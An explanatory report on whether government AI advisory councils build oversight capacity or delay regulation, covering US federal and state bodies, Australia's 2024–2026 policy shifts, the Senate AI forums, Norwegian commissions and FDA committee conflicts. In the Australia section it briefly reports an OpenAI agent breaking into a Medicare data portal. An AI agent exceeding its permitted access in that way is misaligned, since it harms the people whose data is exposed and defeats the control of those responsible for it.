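# Government AI advisory councils: do they build oversight capacity or defer decisions?

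## What AI advisory bodies are, and what would count as oversight capacity

An AI advisory body is a council, commission, task force or expert group that a government appoints to advise it on artificial intelligence. The government is free to reject the advice. These names are used inconsistently, so a "commission" in one state can do the same work as a "task force" in another. Members usually come from universities, companies, government departments, legislatures and campaign groups. They meet for a few months or years, hear evidence and submit a report.

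People disagree about what AI advisory bodies do for governments. A government with few AI experts on staff can use one to get outside expertise, and the advice may lead to a new law or a permanent office. But a government can also use one to put off a decision, since waiting for the body's report is an acceptable reason to delay.

### Advisers, regulators, legislative committees and technical institutes

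*Public Inquiries and Policy Design*, by the policy scholars Stark and Yates, groups grand commissions of inquiry with small expert task forces. These bodies differ greatly in form, but they are all temporary, take evidence from the public, and are independent of the executive to varying degrees. They give advice but don't carry it out, and they have often disbanded by the time ministers decide.

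A regulator is a permanent agency with legal power to write binding rules, demand information and punish those who break the rules. Under US federal law, advisory committees may not make policy or issue regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch*. A parliamentary or legislative committee consists of elected members who answer to the legislature and can amend bills. A technical institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, employs scientists and engineers who measure and test things. That institute published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems in 2023, and roughly three quarters of the state AI officers in a survey reported in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) named the guide as a model for their own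 rules. A technical institute may have no more power to compel anyone than a task force has, but it keeps its staff, who continue to build expertise.

AI advisory bodies are harder to count because it isn't always clear what qualifies as one. Some American states, for example, have assigned the study of AI to a standing committee of legislators.

### From appointment to closure

Most advisory bodies pass through the same steps, starting when a president, minister, governor or legislature decides to create one. That decision can postpone other decisions. Deferral occurs when a government that would otherwise have acted waits because an advisory body is about to start or is still working. Displacement is a stronger form of deferral, in which the government creates an advisory body instead of a binding rule or permanent agency that someone had proposed.

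The founders then write a mandate, which sets the body's questions, deadline and powers, and someone picks the members. This stage can lead to capture, in which advice favours the interests of the people it concerns, or of the government that chose the advisers, because of who sits on the body or who runs it. A secretariat, the staff who research and draft, supports the members, who then deliver their report. The government answers the report or ignores it. Some laws impose a duty to respond, which requires the government to reply by a set date, usually by acting on the recommendations or explaining why not. The adoption rate is the share of recommendations that a government carries out, in full or in part. Finally, the body closes or the government renews it.

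State AI task forces can have less than a year to do their work. According to MultiState's *States Studying AI*, a tracker of state activity, Oklahoma's governor signed an order creating an AI task force on 25 September 2023 and asked for its report by the end of December. Alabama's governor gave a task force on generative AI from February to November 2024 to complete its work. It had seats for seven cabinet members, four legislators and two people from higher education, but none for companies or campaigners.

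A resolution before Alaska's legislature would have required a seven-member task force to report by 31 January 2026 and dissolved it two days later, on 2 February, according to Government Technology. The members would then have had no part in whatever the state did next. The Kansas Health Institute (2026) still listed the resolution as pending on 13 February, so the legislature had not created the task force by the original reporting deadline.

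### The American federal system

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the general statute governing US federal advisory bodies. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, trace it to worries in Congress that committees had multiplied and worked inconsistently and out of view. The Senate committee that reported on the bill feared that, without public scrutiny, advisers could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest".

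The Act covers committees that the President or a federal agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, it exempts committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates and those of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. It also doesn't cover subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, so much of the drafting can happen in private.

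The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do, but it does not specify how to choose members. When an agency creates a committee at its own discretion, it must submit a plan for achieving balance. For committees that Congress or the President requires, the founding text is supposed to establish how to achieve balance.

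The agency announces each meeting, usually 15 days ahead, and the public may attend and read the papers and minutes. The agency may close meetings that involve classified material, proprietary data in grant applications or matters of personal privacy. A federal official must call every meeting, approve its agenda and be present throughout, so the government keeps some control over the proceedings, although members are meant to judge independently. Agencies have complained that complying with these rules is slow and expensive, and some scholars think open meetings discourage candour.

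A committee must also file a charter stating its mission and duties before it first meets, and file it again every two years or stop work. Agencies self-report their committees' costs, members, meetings and recommendations to a public database, which the General Services Administration supports and reviews each year. For presidential committees, the President must also send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year.

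Until recently, about 1,000 committees operated under the Act in a typical year. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report 1,021 for the 2023 fiscal year, 58% of them required by statute. The most complete cost figures are from the 2015 fiscal year, when 1,009 committees with 72,200 members held 7,421 meetings and cost the government about $367.6 million, 56% of it for federal support staff.

Those totals are a misleading measure of policy advice. About half of the members in 2015 were peer reviewers of grant applications at the National Institutes of Health, and one review panel had 11,620 members. Only 133 committees, or 13%, described themselves as boards advising on national policy issues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016). A national AI council is this kind of board.

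The system has also shrunk. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cut some 160 committees by 30 September 2025, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies responsible. That was about 15% of the total and would leave roughly 900. The government regularly closes committees, but not at this pace. Since 1997 it has closed an average of 39 a year and opened 47, according to Bloomberg Government. The health department disbanded 77 boards in 2025, compared with two in the whole of the 2024 fiscal year, according to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. A committee is easy to abolish unless a statute protects it, and when one is abolished the government loses whatever expertise its members brought.

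### How many states have an AI study body

The federal Act does not apply to the states. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 different web searches for each of the 50 states and found 31 with an AI committee. Eighteen had published at least one report. The oldest body in that group was Vermont's 2018 task force, and nearly all the others dated from 2023 or 2024.

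An earlier count, in *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), was slightly higher. It listed 34 states studying AI, of which 24 had created a new group and 10 had given the job to a standing committee. Migineishvili and colleagues also included existing committees with a new AI assignment, so neither total counts only advisory bodies. Roughly half to two thirds of the states had some AI study body, depending on which kinds are counted. The number may be higher now, because legislators kept proposing more. The Kansas Health Institute's *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* lists 16 bills and resolutions on such bodies, across 13 states and territories, in the 2025 session.

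Many states first responded to AI by setting up an advisory body. When the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) asked its members in 2024 what their states had done about AI, the most common answer, given by 78%, was creating advisory committees and task forces.

### The four components of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a government's lasting ability to examine AI systems and act on what it finds. It consists of legal powers, skilled staff, access to non-public information, and secure funding. Each should produce evidence that an outsider can check. NASCIO's 2026 survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories, which StateScoop reported in November, gives some idea of how often that evidence is missing.

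| Component | Observable sign | What state AI officers reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A law or order under which an office can set binding rules and enforce them | 44% can set statewide AI policies and standards alone; just over half can enforce compliance |
| Skilled staff | Technical posts, filled, on the permanent payroll | 75% named insufficient staffing among their biggest challenges |
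| Access to non-public information | A right to demand documents, test results or the system itself, and evidence of its use | 83% have a process for agencies to submit proposed uses of AI for review |
| Secure funding | A recurring line in the budget | 56% have no dedicated AI budget |

These officers mostly oversee their own government's use of AI, such as chatbots that agencies must submit for review. Making an unwilling company hand over its safety tests takes a law. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of the access a state would need to oversee the AI industry.

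Requiring capacity to be "lasting" also excludes a lot. NASCIO counted at least 46 states with someone in charge of AI, but most of the officers it surveyed held posts that a state chief information officer had created by directive, without a statute or executive order. The next chief information officer could presumably reverse that directive. Three quarters of the officers were the first to hold their job in its current form, so few of these posts have yet passed to a second person.

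No single component of oversight capacity does much without the others. A regulator with strong powers but no engineers will struggle to understand the information it obtains, and engineers with no right to information can study only what companies choose to publish. Expertise is a particular concern in state legislatures. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (Shields and Agbo Eje, 2026) found that very few state legislators had any background in AI, and recommended that states place the expertise in legislative staff and other offices. An advisory body can fill the gap for a year, but it adds to capacity only if the government still employs someone who knows the subject after the body closes.

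Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) uses "capacity" differently, to mean a workforce trained to use AI well. The nonprofit, which works on government technology, rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and placed 26 of the 51 in its top two tiers for "readiness" but only seven in those tiers for measuring the results of their AI projects. The readiness score also gives credit for governance structures, including advisory councils, so it would be circular to use a high score as evidence that councils produce capacity.

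### Three outcomes, and the problem of the missing comparison

An advisory body's work may lead to new oversight capacity, to a policy change without new capacity, or to neither. It leads to new capacity when, for example, a task force proposes an AI office and the legislature creates it with powers, staff and a budget. If a commission instead recommends a ban on deceptive AI-generated election videos, the legislature passes it, and prosecutors enforce it with their existing staff and budget, the law changes but the state can examine AI systems no better than before.

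Deferral is a separate question, because any of the three can come with a delay. A body that delays a decision for two years but leaves behind a working agency has both deferred the decision and built oversight capacity, and a fair assessment has to weigh the delay against the agency.

Real cases are difficult to sort because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the body. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have caused the laws, but it is at least as plausible that legislatures already inclined to regulate AI were also more inclined to set up committees. In that case, the laws might have passed without the committees, possibly sooner.

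At least four states have passed AI laws without a study body. By late 2025 only 12 states had not enacted any AI legislation, according to a Council of State Governments report covered by Government Technology (2025). Even by the wider count, only 34 states had a study body, so at least four of the other 16 must have legislated without one. New York may be an example. Its legislature voted in 2023 to create a temporary commission on regulating AI, but Governor Hochul vetoed the bill along with many other proposed study commissions. In 2025 New York's legislators introduced more AI bills than those of any other state.

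States enact so many AI laws that almost any broad recommendation will resemble one of them, even if only by coincidence. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 159 enacted in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. The counts are also uncertain. Tech Policy Press had counted 121 AI laws enacted by the middle of 2025, while Dawson and colleagues counted 22 at almost the same date, probably because trackers define an AI law differently. Someone who wanted to credit a task force with results, or deny it any, could therefore make much of their case by choosing which tracker to use.

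A published report doesn't show whether an advisory body has built oversight capacity. The 18 state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues read ran from 5 to 100 pages and discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks. None discussed the possibility of AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48% of the research literature used for comparison. A state can publish such a report without becoming any better able to oversee AI. But an ignored report is not proof of failure. Stark and Yates point out that an inquiry can shape public debate and give activists something to cite years later, even if its recommendations are never acted on.

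Comparing the situation before and after an advisory body's work gives better evidence of its effect. If a bill for an AI regulator was advancing when the government appointed its advisers, and the bill then stopped, that suggests displacement. If a report makes a specific proposal that no earlier bill contained, and the proposal soon becomes law in similar words, the body probably influenced the law. To assess capacity, researchers can check for the four signs when the body was appointed and again a year or two after it closed, then check whether similar governments without such a body acquired them over the same period.

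## Why governments appoint advisory bodies, and whether doing so delays action

Politicians usually say they appoint advisory bodies to learn from a failure, hear from experts or restore public confidence. They rarely admit to doing so to delay a decision, a practice that sceptics in Britain call kicking the ball into the long grass.

Appointing an advisory body could delay action in at least three ways. Newspapers and voters may lose interest once someone is looking into the matter, which takes the pressure off ministers. Legislators who were ready to act may wait for the report. Or the government may appoint the body in place of another measure, as Congress did in 1974, when it created a temporary privacy study commission instead of the permanent privacy board in a Senate bill.

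Each way an advisory body could delay action would leave different evidence. If attention fades, news coverage should decline. If legislators wait for the body's report, bills should stall until it arrives. If the body displaces another proposal, that proposal should disappear when the body is announced.

### Public attention after an appointment

In *Scything the grass*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) tested the claim about fading attention on 40 British events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed public inquiries into 18 of them, including the King's Cross fire, the Hillsborough football disaster and the death of the weapons expert David Kelly. Each of the other 22, such as the poll tax riots and the collapse of Barings bank, prompted a call in a national newspaper for an inquiry, but ministers did not appoint one at the time.

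He included only inquiries that ministers had been free to refuse, that sat outside the executive, and that investigated past events in public. He left out inquiries into events under an earlier government of another party, because ministers have little to fear from those.

To measure attention, he counted the articles about each event in two broadsheet newspapers over eight weeks, which he divided into four fortnights. A comparison of coverage before and after each appointment would have been simpler. But ministers had appointed eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event, so there was hardly any "before" to measure. He compared how quickly coverage declined instead, using this model:

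coverage = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × inquiry + β₃ × (inquiry × time)

"Inquiry" is 1 if ministers appointed one and 0 if they did not. β₁ is the rate at which coverage changes without an inquiry, and β₂ allows the two groups to start at different levels. β₃ is how much that rate differs when there is an inquiry. If appointing an inquiry draws attention away from an issue, β₃ should be clearly negative.

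Coverage fell steeply in both groups, but not significantly faster where ministers had appointed an inquiry (p = 0.229). If inquiries had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time.

An earlier version of Sulitzeanu-Kenan's analysis seemed to support the long-grass claim, but it compared events that had inquiries with events that had started with much less coverage. The most heavily covered events lose the most coverage in the first few weeks, with or without an inquiry. The correlation between an event's initial coverage and its drop over the next fortnight was 0.92. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan switched to comparison events with heavier initial coverage, the apparent effect disappeared. He suspects that politicians, journalists and academics have made the same mistake of crediting the inquiry when a huge story shrinks after ministers appoint one.

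Even after matching, events with inquiries averaged 56 articles per newspaper at the start, against about 36 for those without. That imbalance would tend to make inquiries appear to speed up the decline, so it probably doesn't explain why he found no effect.

The small sample is a more serious weakness, because a study of 40 events could easily miss a modest effect. Ministers may also appoint inquiries into the stories they expect to last longest. If so, an inquiry could shorten a story that still lasts about as long as others. Eight weeks is also a short period for judging whether an inquiry buries an issue, since a minister who appoints a task force for a year presumably cares more about how many people are still asking questions when it reports.

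The result is also weak evidence about AI councils, though it is good evidence against the best-known version of the long-grass claim. Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded bodies set up to advise on future policy, which is what most AI advisory bodies do. The events he studied were mostly sudden, like a fire or a train crash, and coverage of a sudden event has a peak to fall from. Governments have appointed many AI task forces without any such event.

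### Blame and the decision to appoint

Ministers may appoint an inquiry in the hope that it will make a story fade faster, even if it doesn't. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) compared issues that led British politicians to appoint an inquiry with a random sample from 620 issues that did not. He found that short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media coverage and the government's popularity strongly influenced the decision.

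The two British studies are compatible, because ministers can want to escape blame without succeeding. They may believe as firmly as their critics do that appointing an inquiry shelves an issue. An appointment may also give them an answer for critics ("we are looking into it") and some control over when the conclusions appear. President George W. Bush, for example, gave the Robb-Silberman Commission on intelligence about Iraqi weapons a deadline after the 2004 election. However, Sulitzeanu-Kenan reports that an earlier experiment did not support the idea that appointing an inquiry makes ministers look personally uninvolved.

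Cisternas studied expert commissions in Chile from 1990 to 2022, which were probably closer to AI advisory bodies than British disaster inquiries are. Cisternas compiled a list of commissions from archives, measured critical events with a database built from billions of media records, and used statistical models to estimate how such events affected the chance that a commission would be appointed.

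Chilean governments used commissions more when public disapproval of the president was high and when critical events were frequent. They used commissions less when events were severe or prolonged. Cisternas explains this as a calculation of political risk. A commission can help a government avoid blame, but it also gives authority to experts, which the government may find too dangerous in a grave crisis.

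If this holds for AI, an unpopular government facing steady bad headlines is more likely to set up a task force than one in the middle of a catastrophe. The research on appointments in Britain and Chile covers motives and circumstances, but not how long decisions took afterwards. A government could appoint a commission for selfish reasons and still get useful advice on time.

### Australia from 2024 to 2026

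Australia provides unusually good evidence on delay because its Senate ordered the government to release documents about an AI advisory body the government had planned and then abandoned.

In 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, wanted a temporary AI Expert Group to help with proposed rules and a permanent AI Advisory Body. The 2024–25 budget set aside a combined A$21.6 million for the permanent body and the National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

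The temporary group contributed to a concrete proposal within the year, when the government consulted it on a paper about high-risk AI. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, the paper defined that category, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for it, and set out options for enforcing them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, until 4 October.

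In November, a Senate committee chose among those options. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, with a list of high-risk uses that explicitly includes general-purpose models, such as large language models. By the end of 2024, the government had a detailed proposal, comments on it, and the committee's advice to legislate.

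By February 2025, Husic had asked 12 nominees for the permanent body to send in their paperwork. Officials had chosen them from 275 applicants, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. BABL AI's *Australia Scraps Planned AI Advisory Body After 15-Month Recruitment Process* (2026) gives the figure as 270, citing Australia's public broadcaster. The nominees then heard nothing for six months.

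In May, Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a cabinet reshuffle. In August, an official asked Ayres' office for permission to tell the nominees and the unsuccessful applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser gave permission to tell only the nominees. If they asked why, staff were to mention "the rapidly evolving landscape of AI". By then, 15 months after the original announcement, the department had spent A$188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and probity advice.

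The public found out in December from the government's answer to a Senate question. Hawke (2025), the opposition's industry spokesman, complained in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* that business had lost a forum for influencing AI regulation. His complaint suggests that governments also create such bodies to give interest groups a way to reach ministers.

The government had also dropped the mandatory guardrails. The Productivity Commission, a government research agency, had urged it to pause work on them and to pass AI-specific laws only as a last resort. The commission thought AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Briefings in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) scheduled the announcement of a new AI Safety Institute for 25 November and the release of a National AI Plan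 for 2 December. According to the department's *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators would remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields under the plan, and the institute would support them.

The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no statutory powers. The department expected it to be operating from April 2026, with A$29.8 million over its first four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Its four teams were to track risks, test advanced AI systems, advise agencies and work with regulators. In AAP's *AI on a budget*, Ayres defended keeping the institute inside the department and said he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice there.

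In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee. Its six members are senior officials, including the head of the AI Safety Institute and the privacy commissioner. They give agencies non-binding advice on the government's own riskier uses of AI. The committee does not replace the cancelled body, which would have included people from business, universities and civil society.

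The government changed course again in July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027, and created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. Most of the detail concerned artists' rights and data centres' use of power and water. Even so, *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, described the shift from voluntary to mandatory rules as a reversal.

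In September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June, and it commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies will have to let outsiders evaluate their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, and the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute will carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

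### Which Australian steps were deferral

| Step | Deferral or change of policy? |
|---|---|
| Temporary expert group, 2024 | Neither; it fed into a proposed rule within the year |
| Recruitment for the permanent body, 2024–25 | Deferral of outside advice, but with no clear effect on the guardrails |
| Guardrails dropped, 2025 | Change of policy |
| AI Safety Institute announced, November 2025 | Change of policy, with some new capacity |
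| AI Review Committee, June 2026 | Neither; it covers only the government's own use of AI |
| Mandatory standards and regulator, July–November 2026 | Change of policy, back towards binding rules |

Legislators didn't wait for the permanent advisory body, which never met. The guardrails paper and the Senate committee's report both appeared while officials were still choosing its members. The guardrails survived until Husic lost his job, though he may have found it convenient to say that expert advice was on its way. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the process "evaporated" when Ayres took over, after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice.

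It is harder to say whether the AI Safety Institute displaced the guardrails. The government announced the institute just as it was turning away from binding rules, and an institute without legal powers constrains companies less than a law does. But the institute has permanent staff and continuing funding, which the cancelled advisory body might not have had. Soon after the July announcement, the Attorney-General's Department reported that the institute had begun testing frontier AI systems. Australia therefore gained technical capacity but gave up, for a time, the legal powers that would have made that capacity more useful. Fraser thinks the institute's budget is far too small for everything it is supposed to do.

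The detour caused a substantial delay. If Parliament passes the new standards in early 2027, it will do so more than two years after the consultation on the guardrails closed. The new law may also be narrower than the 2024 proposal. In mid-2026, the law firm Lander & Rogers described the government's plans as more targeted. Nobody can say whether the guardrails would have been in force by the time of the Medicare breach, or whether they would have prevented it.

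The government announced mandatory standards in July and heard about OpenAI's breach only in September, so the breach did not cause the return to binding rules. But it probably explains the decision to launch the safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents as a response to the breach. This fits the political scientist Jordan Tama's finding that commissions formed after a crisis tend to achieve more than others.

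The November decision also shows that a government can act before its advisers report. A committee with a broad remit to study AI, including whether existing laws were adequate, was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government announced its regulator 20 days before that deadline. The rapid review had taken about two months, but some of its recommendations were easy to accept because they were only to "consider" a change, such as mandatory incident reporting or new criminal penalties.

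Governments can also delay action long after they receive a report. In July 2023, a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended regulating automated decisions in government. Three years later, ministers were still promising to develop a framework, and Fraser notes that they presented it as one of their new AI safety priorities.

### The US Senate's AI Insight Forums

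In late 2023, four US senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, with technology executives, researchers, campaigners and others. In May 2024 the senators published a roadmap of policies for Senate committees to consider. The forums did much the same work as an advisory body, but were not quite one because they had no fixed membership.

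Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". In their view, senators already had plenty of evidence and ideas, and the forums had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process that industry dominated. They also objected to the roadmap's proposal to spend US$32 billion on AI research and development, which they feared would mainly benefit the companies that supply AI infrastructure.

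The organisers saw the forums as a quick way to educate senators from both parties, alongside ordinary committee work. They offered the roadmap as a starting point for bipartisan bills and left the drafting to the committees.

No comprehensive law followed the forums. In March 2026, *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) still listed the United States among the countries without one. A successful stalling tactic would have this result, but a divided Congress might also have failed to pass a law without any forums. Kak and Myers West do not name a bill that the forums displaced.

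They are more persuasive about timing. About eight months passed between the first forum and the roadmap, and by then an election was approaching. Kak and Myers West warned that the chance to pass anything was "swiftly closing". A delay of that length is more likely to stop a bill near the end of a Congress than at the start, because bills that have not passed by the end expire and their sponsors have to start again.

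### When waiting is worth its cost

Governments have good reason to study AI before regulating it, since few legislators know the subject and a law depends heavily on definitions that are easy to get wrong. Australia's temporary expert group shows what a short study can contribute. Before 2024 the government had no detailed proposal for deciding which uses of AI counted as high-risk. After the guardrails paper proposed a definition, the Senate committee could recommend specific changes to it.

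Passing a detailed law early also has its difficulties. Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out that the European Union has struggled to put its rules on high-risk AI into practice. They also describe a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge identified almost 50 years ago. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows what rules it needs, and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

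People use this dilemma to argue both for studying AI first, because early rules may address the wrong problems, and for acting before companies and customers come to depend on a harmful practice. Waiting also creates uncertainty. Business groups often ask governments for predictable rules, and Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that Australia's unfinished reforms made its rules harder to predict. They counted at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on government use of AI alone, while courts had heard almost no test cases in several important areas of law.

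Whether it is worth delaying a law to study it depends partly on how likely the law is to pass afterwards. Suppose a law passed today would prevent 80 units of harm a year, while one passed after a year of study would prevent 100. Over ten years, the first would prevent 800 units and the second 900, so waiting is better if the studied law is certain to pass. If the chance that it never passes is above one in nine, or about 11%, acting now is better.

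The result changes if today's draft would prevent only 40 units a year. Acting now would then prevent 400 units, and waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the law is above about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government should worry less about the length of a study than about how bad its current draft is and whether the law will still have support after the study.

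The calculation assumes that legislators can't improve the first law later. If they can pass it now, study for a year and then amend it, they prevent 80 units in the first year and 900 over the next nine, for a total of 980. That is more than waiting would prevent, even if the studied law were certain to pass. So the case for delay depends on amendments being difficult, or on the first law doing harm that would be hard to undo.

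Governments can often act on what they already know while studying the rest. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, doesn't require a perfect definition of high-risk AI. Bello y Villarino and Fraser note that several governments in Australia's region have been passing AI laws mainly to give themselves power to respond when they think it necessary. An advisory body could then work out the detailed rules without delaying those powers.

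Waiting makes sense when a specific question remains unanswered, the answer would change the law, and the people who want the law are likely to be in office when the answer arrives. It makes less sense when serious or irreversible harm is likely in the meantime. Australia had a good reason to study its guardrails in early 2024, when it still needed a workable definition of high-risk AI. By November it had a proposal and a committee's recommendation to legislate, so it had less to gain from further advice, and six months later Husic was no longer the minister.

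## How members are chosen, and when advice is captured

The choice of members can determine much of an advisory body's advice in advance, because people who already agree with a minister or a company won't need persuading.

Capture by industry often begins when a government looks for expertise in good faith. Many people who understand advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them or take research money from those companies, so a government that wants knowledgeable advisers appoints some of these people. They know more than the other members about what is feasible. When they object that a proposal is unworkable, the others may not be able to tell whether it is unworkable or merely expensive, and the council weakens or drops it.

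The appointing government can capture a council more easily, because it writes the mandate, picks the members and usually supplies the secretariat. If the council then agrees with the minister, the minister can present its report as independent advice.

Industry and government can also capture a council at the same time. A government that wants light regulation can get advice supporting it by appointing company executives, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether industry or the government captured the council.

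### How Norwegian governments steer their commissions

The best evidence on government control comes from Norway, which appointed nearly 35 temporary commissions a year between 1972 and 2016. For *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021) interviewed 15 civil servants and 11 academics who had worked on or with these commissions. They then looked for the patterns from the interviews in data on 413 commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018, with 4,066 members and 1,452 secretaries.

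None of the civil servants could recall a minister trying to interfere with a commission while it was working, but ministers had less visible ways to influence one, through its mandate and its membership. One health official described a commission that was asked whether a programme should continue, and said the mandate's wording made it "pretty explicit" that the commission should propose cuts. Other interviewees said ministers wanted their own people on a commission, or members connected to a particular party.

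Civil servants also used the mandate and the membership to shape the advice, since they write the first draft of the mandate and the first list of names. They also intervened after the work had begun. Ministry employees made up 63% of the secretaries, and secretaries usually do much of the writing. One academic found that the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. A chairman who told the secretaries to take instructions from him, not the finance ministry, said they "got furious".

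Hesstvedt and Christensen suggest that civil servants can do this because their role is ambiguous. When an official tells a commission that an idea won't work, the official may be giving neutral information or the ministry's opinion. If a minister made the same remark, it would obviously be interference, and an academic with a secure university job could tell the newspapers about it.

To measure political selection, they counted academics with more than one appointment, all from left governments or all from centre-right governments. The average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, or more than a fifth, fit this description. That figure probably overstates partisanship. If both sides appointed equally often and ignored politics, an academic with two appointments would still have a 50% chance of receiving both from the same side.

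The differences between ministries are more convincing, because chance should affect all of them. Commissions under the powerful finance ministry had significantly more of these one-sided academics than other commissions, and more secretaries and senior officials from the ministry. The culture ministry, which is weak and attracts little political interest, tended to control its commissions least. Finance ministers and prime ministers now care about AI, so AI bodies may face more steering than the average commission.

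The study does not show whether the steering changed what commissions recommended. Norway also has a professional civil service with few political appointees, and Hesstvedt and Christensen expect their results to apply better to northern Europe than to the United States.

A commission's published list of members may not show their party ties. The draft paper *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions* (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2025) matched 15,124 appointments to Norwegian commissions with the names of 244,430 politicians, mostly candidates in local and national elections. About 25% of the appointees had a party affiliation, but governments had appointed only 5% as politicians. The other affiliated appointees were listed under another occupation.

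Norwegian governments evidently favour their own parties when appointing commission members, but only modestly, and they still include the opposition. A party was 6.8 percentage points more likely to have someone on a given commission when it was in government than when it was in opposition. This advantage was largest just after a cabinet took office and then shrank. A party's representation also rose and fell with its seats in parliament, and most commissions with members from two or more parties included both government and opposition parties.

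Party ties are also a poor guide to how much control a ministry exerts. The finance ministry exerted the most control in the earlier study, apparently without needing party members to do it. About 85% of members on its commissions had no party affiliation, compared with 60% under the local government ministry.

Appointing more academics may not protect a commission from ministers and lobbyists, because the government can choose which academics to appoint. The one-sided appointees in the Norwegian data were all academics. Christensen and Hesstvedt (2019), in *Expertisation or greater representation?*, found that academics' share of seats on Norwegian commissions rose markedly between 1972 and 2016, while interest groups' share was flat or fell. By 2023 academics held about 40% of new appointments. Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues (2025), in *Experts in governance*, compared more than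 6,700 commissions with 73,000 members in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. They found that the role of academics had diverged between the four countries, which they attribute to differences in how each had adapted its commission system. A government therefore has real freedom to decide what share of a commission's seats academics get.

### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

Researchers can rarely measure industry influence on advisers, because most advisory bodies publish one agreed report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an exception because its advisory committees vote on particular drugs, and the agency has records of how each member voted and which companies had paid them.

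*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had financial ties to the sponsor (the company that makes the drug) with members who had no ties to any affected company.

Her results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 3, which is a 75% chance. The last column of the table applies her ratios to an imaginary member who would have a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor if they had no ties.

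| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64%, not distinguishable from 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

FDA advisory committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour, and those who sat on its advisory boards were much more likely to. The votes of members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from those of members with no ties. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press summary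 of the study.

One explanation is that rival interests cancel out. A doctor who advises two competing companies may help one and hurt the other by voting for a drug. Another explanation is that the best experts attract the most clients and are confident enough to ignore them. The sponsor-only result also doesn't prove bias, because a company may invite doctors who already think highly of its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for it without the money.

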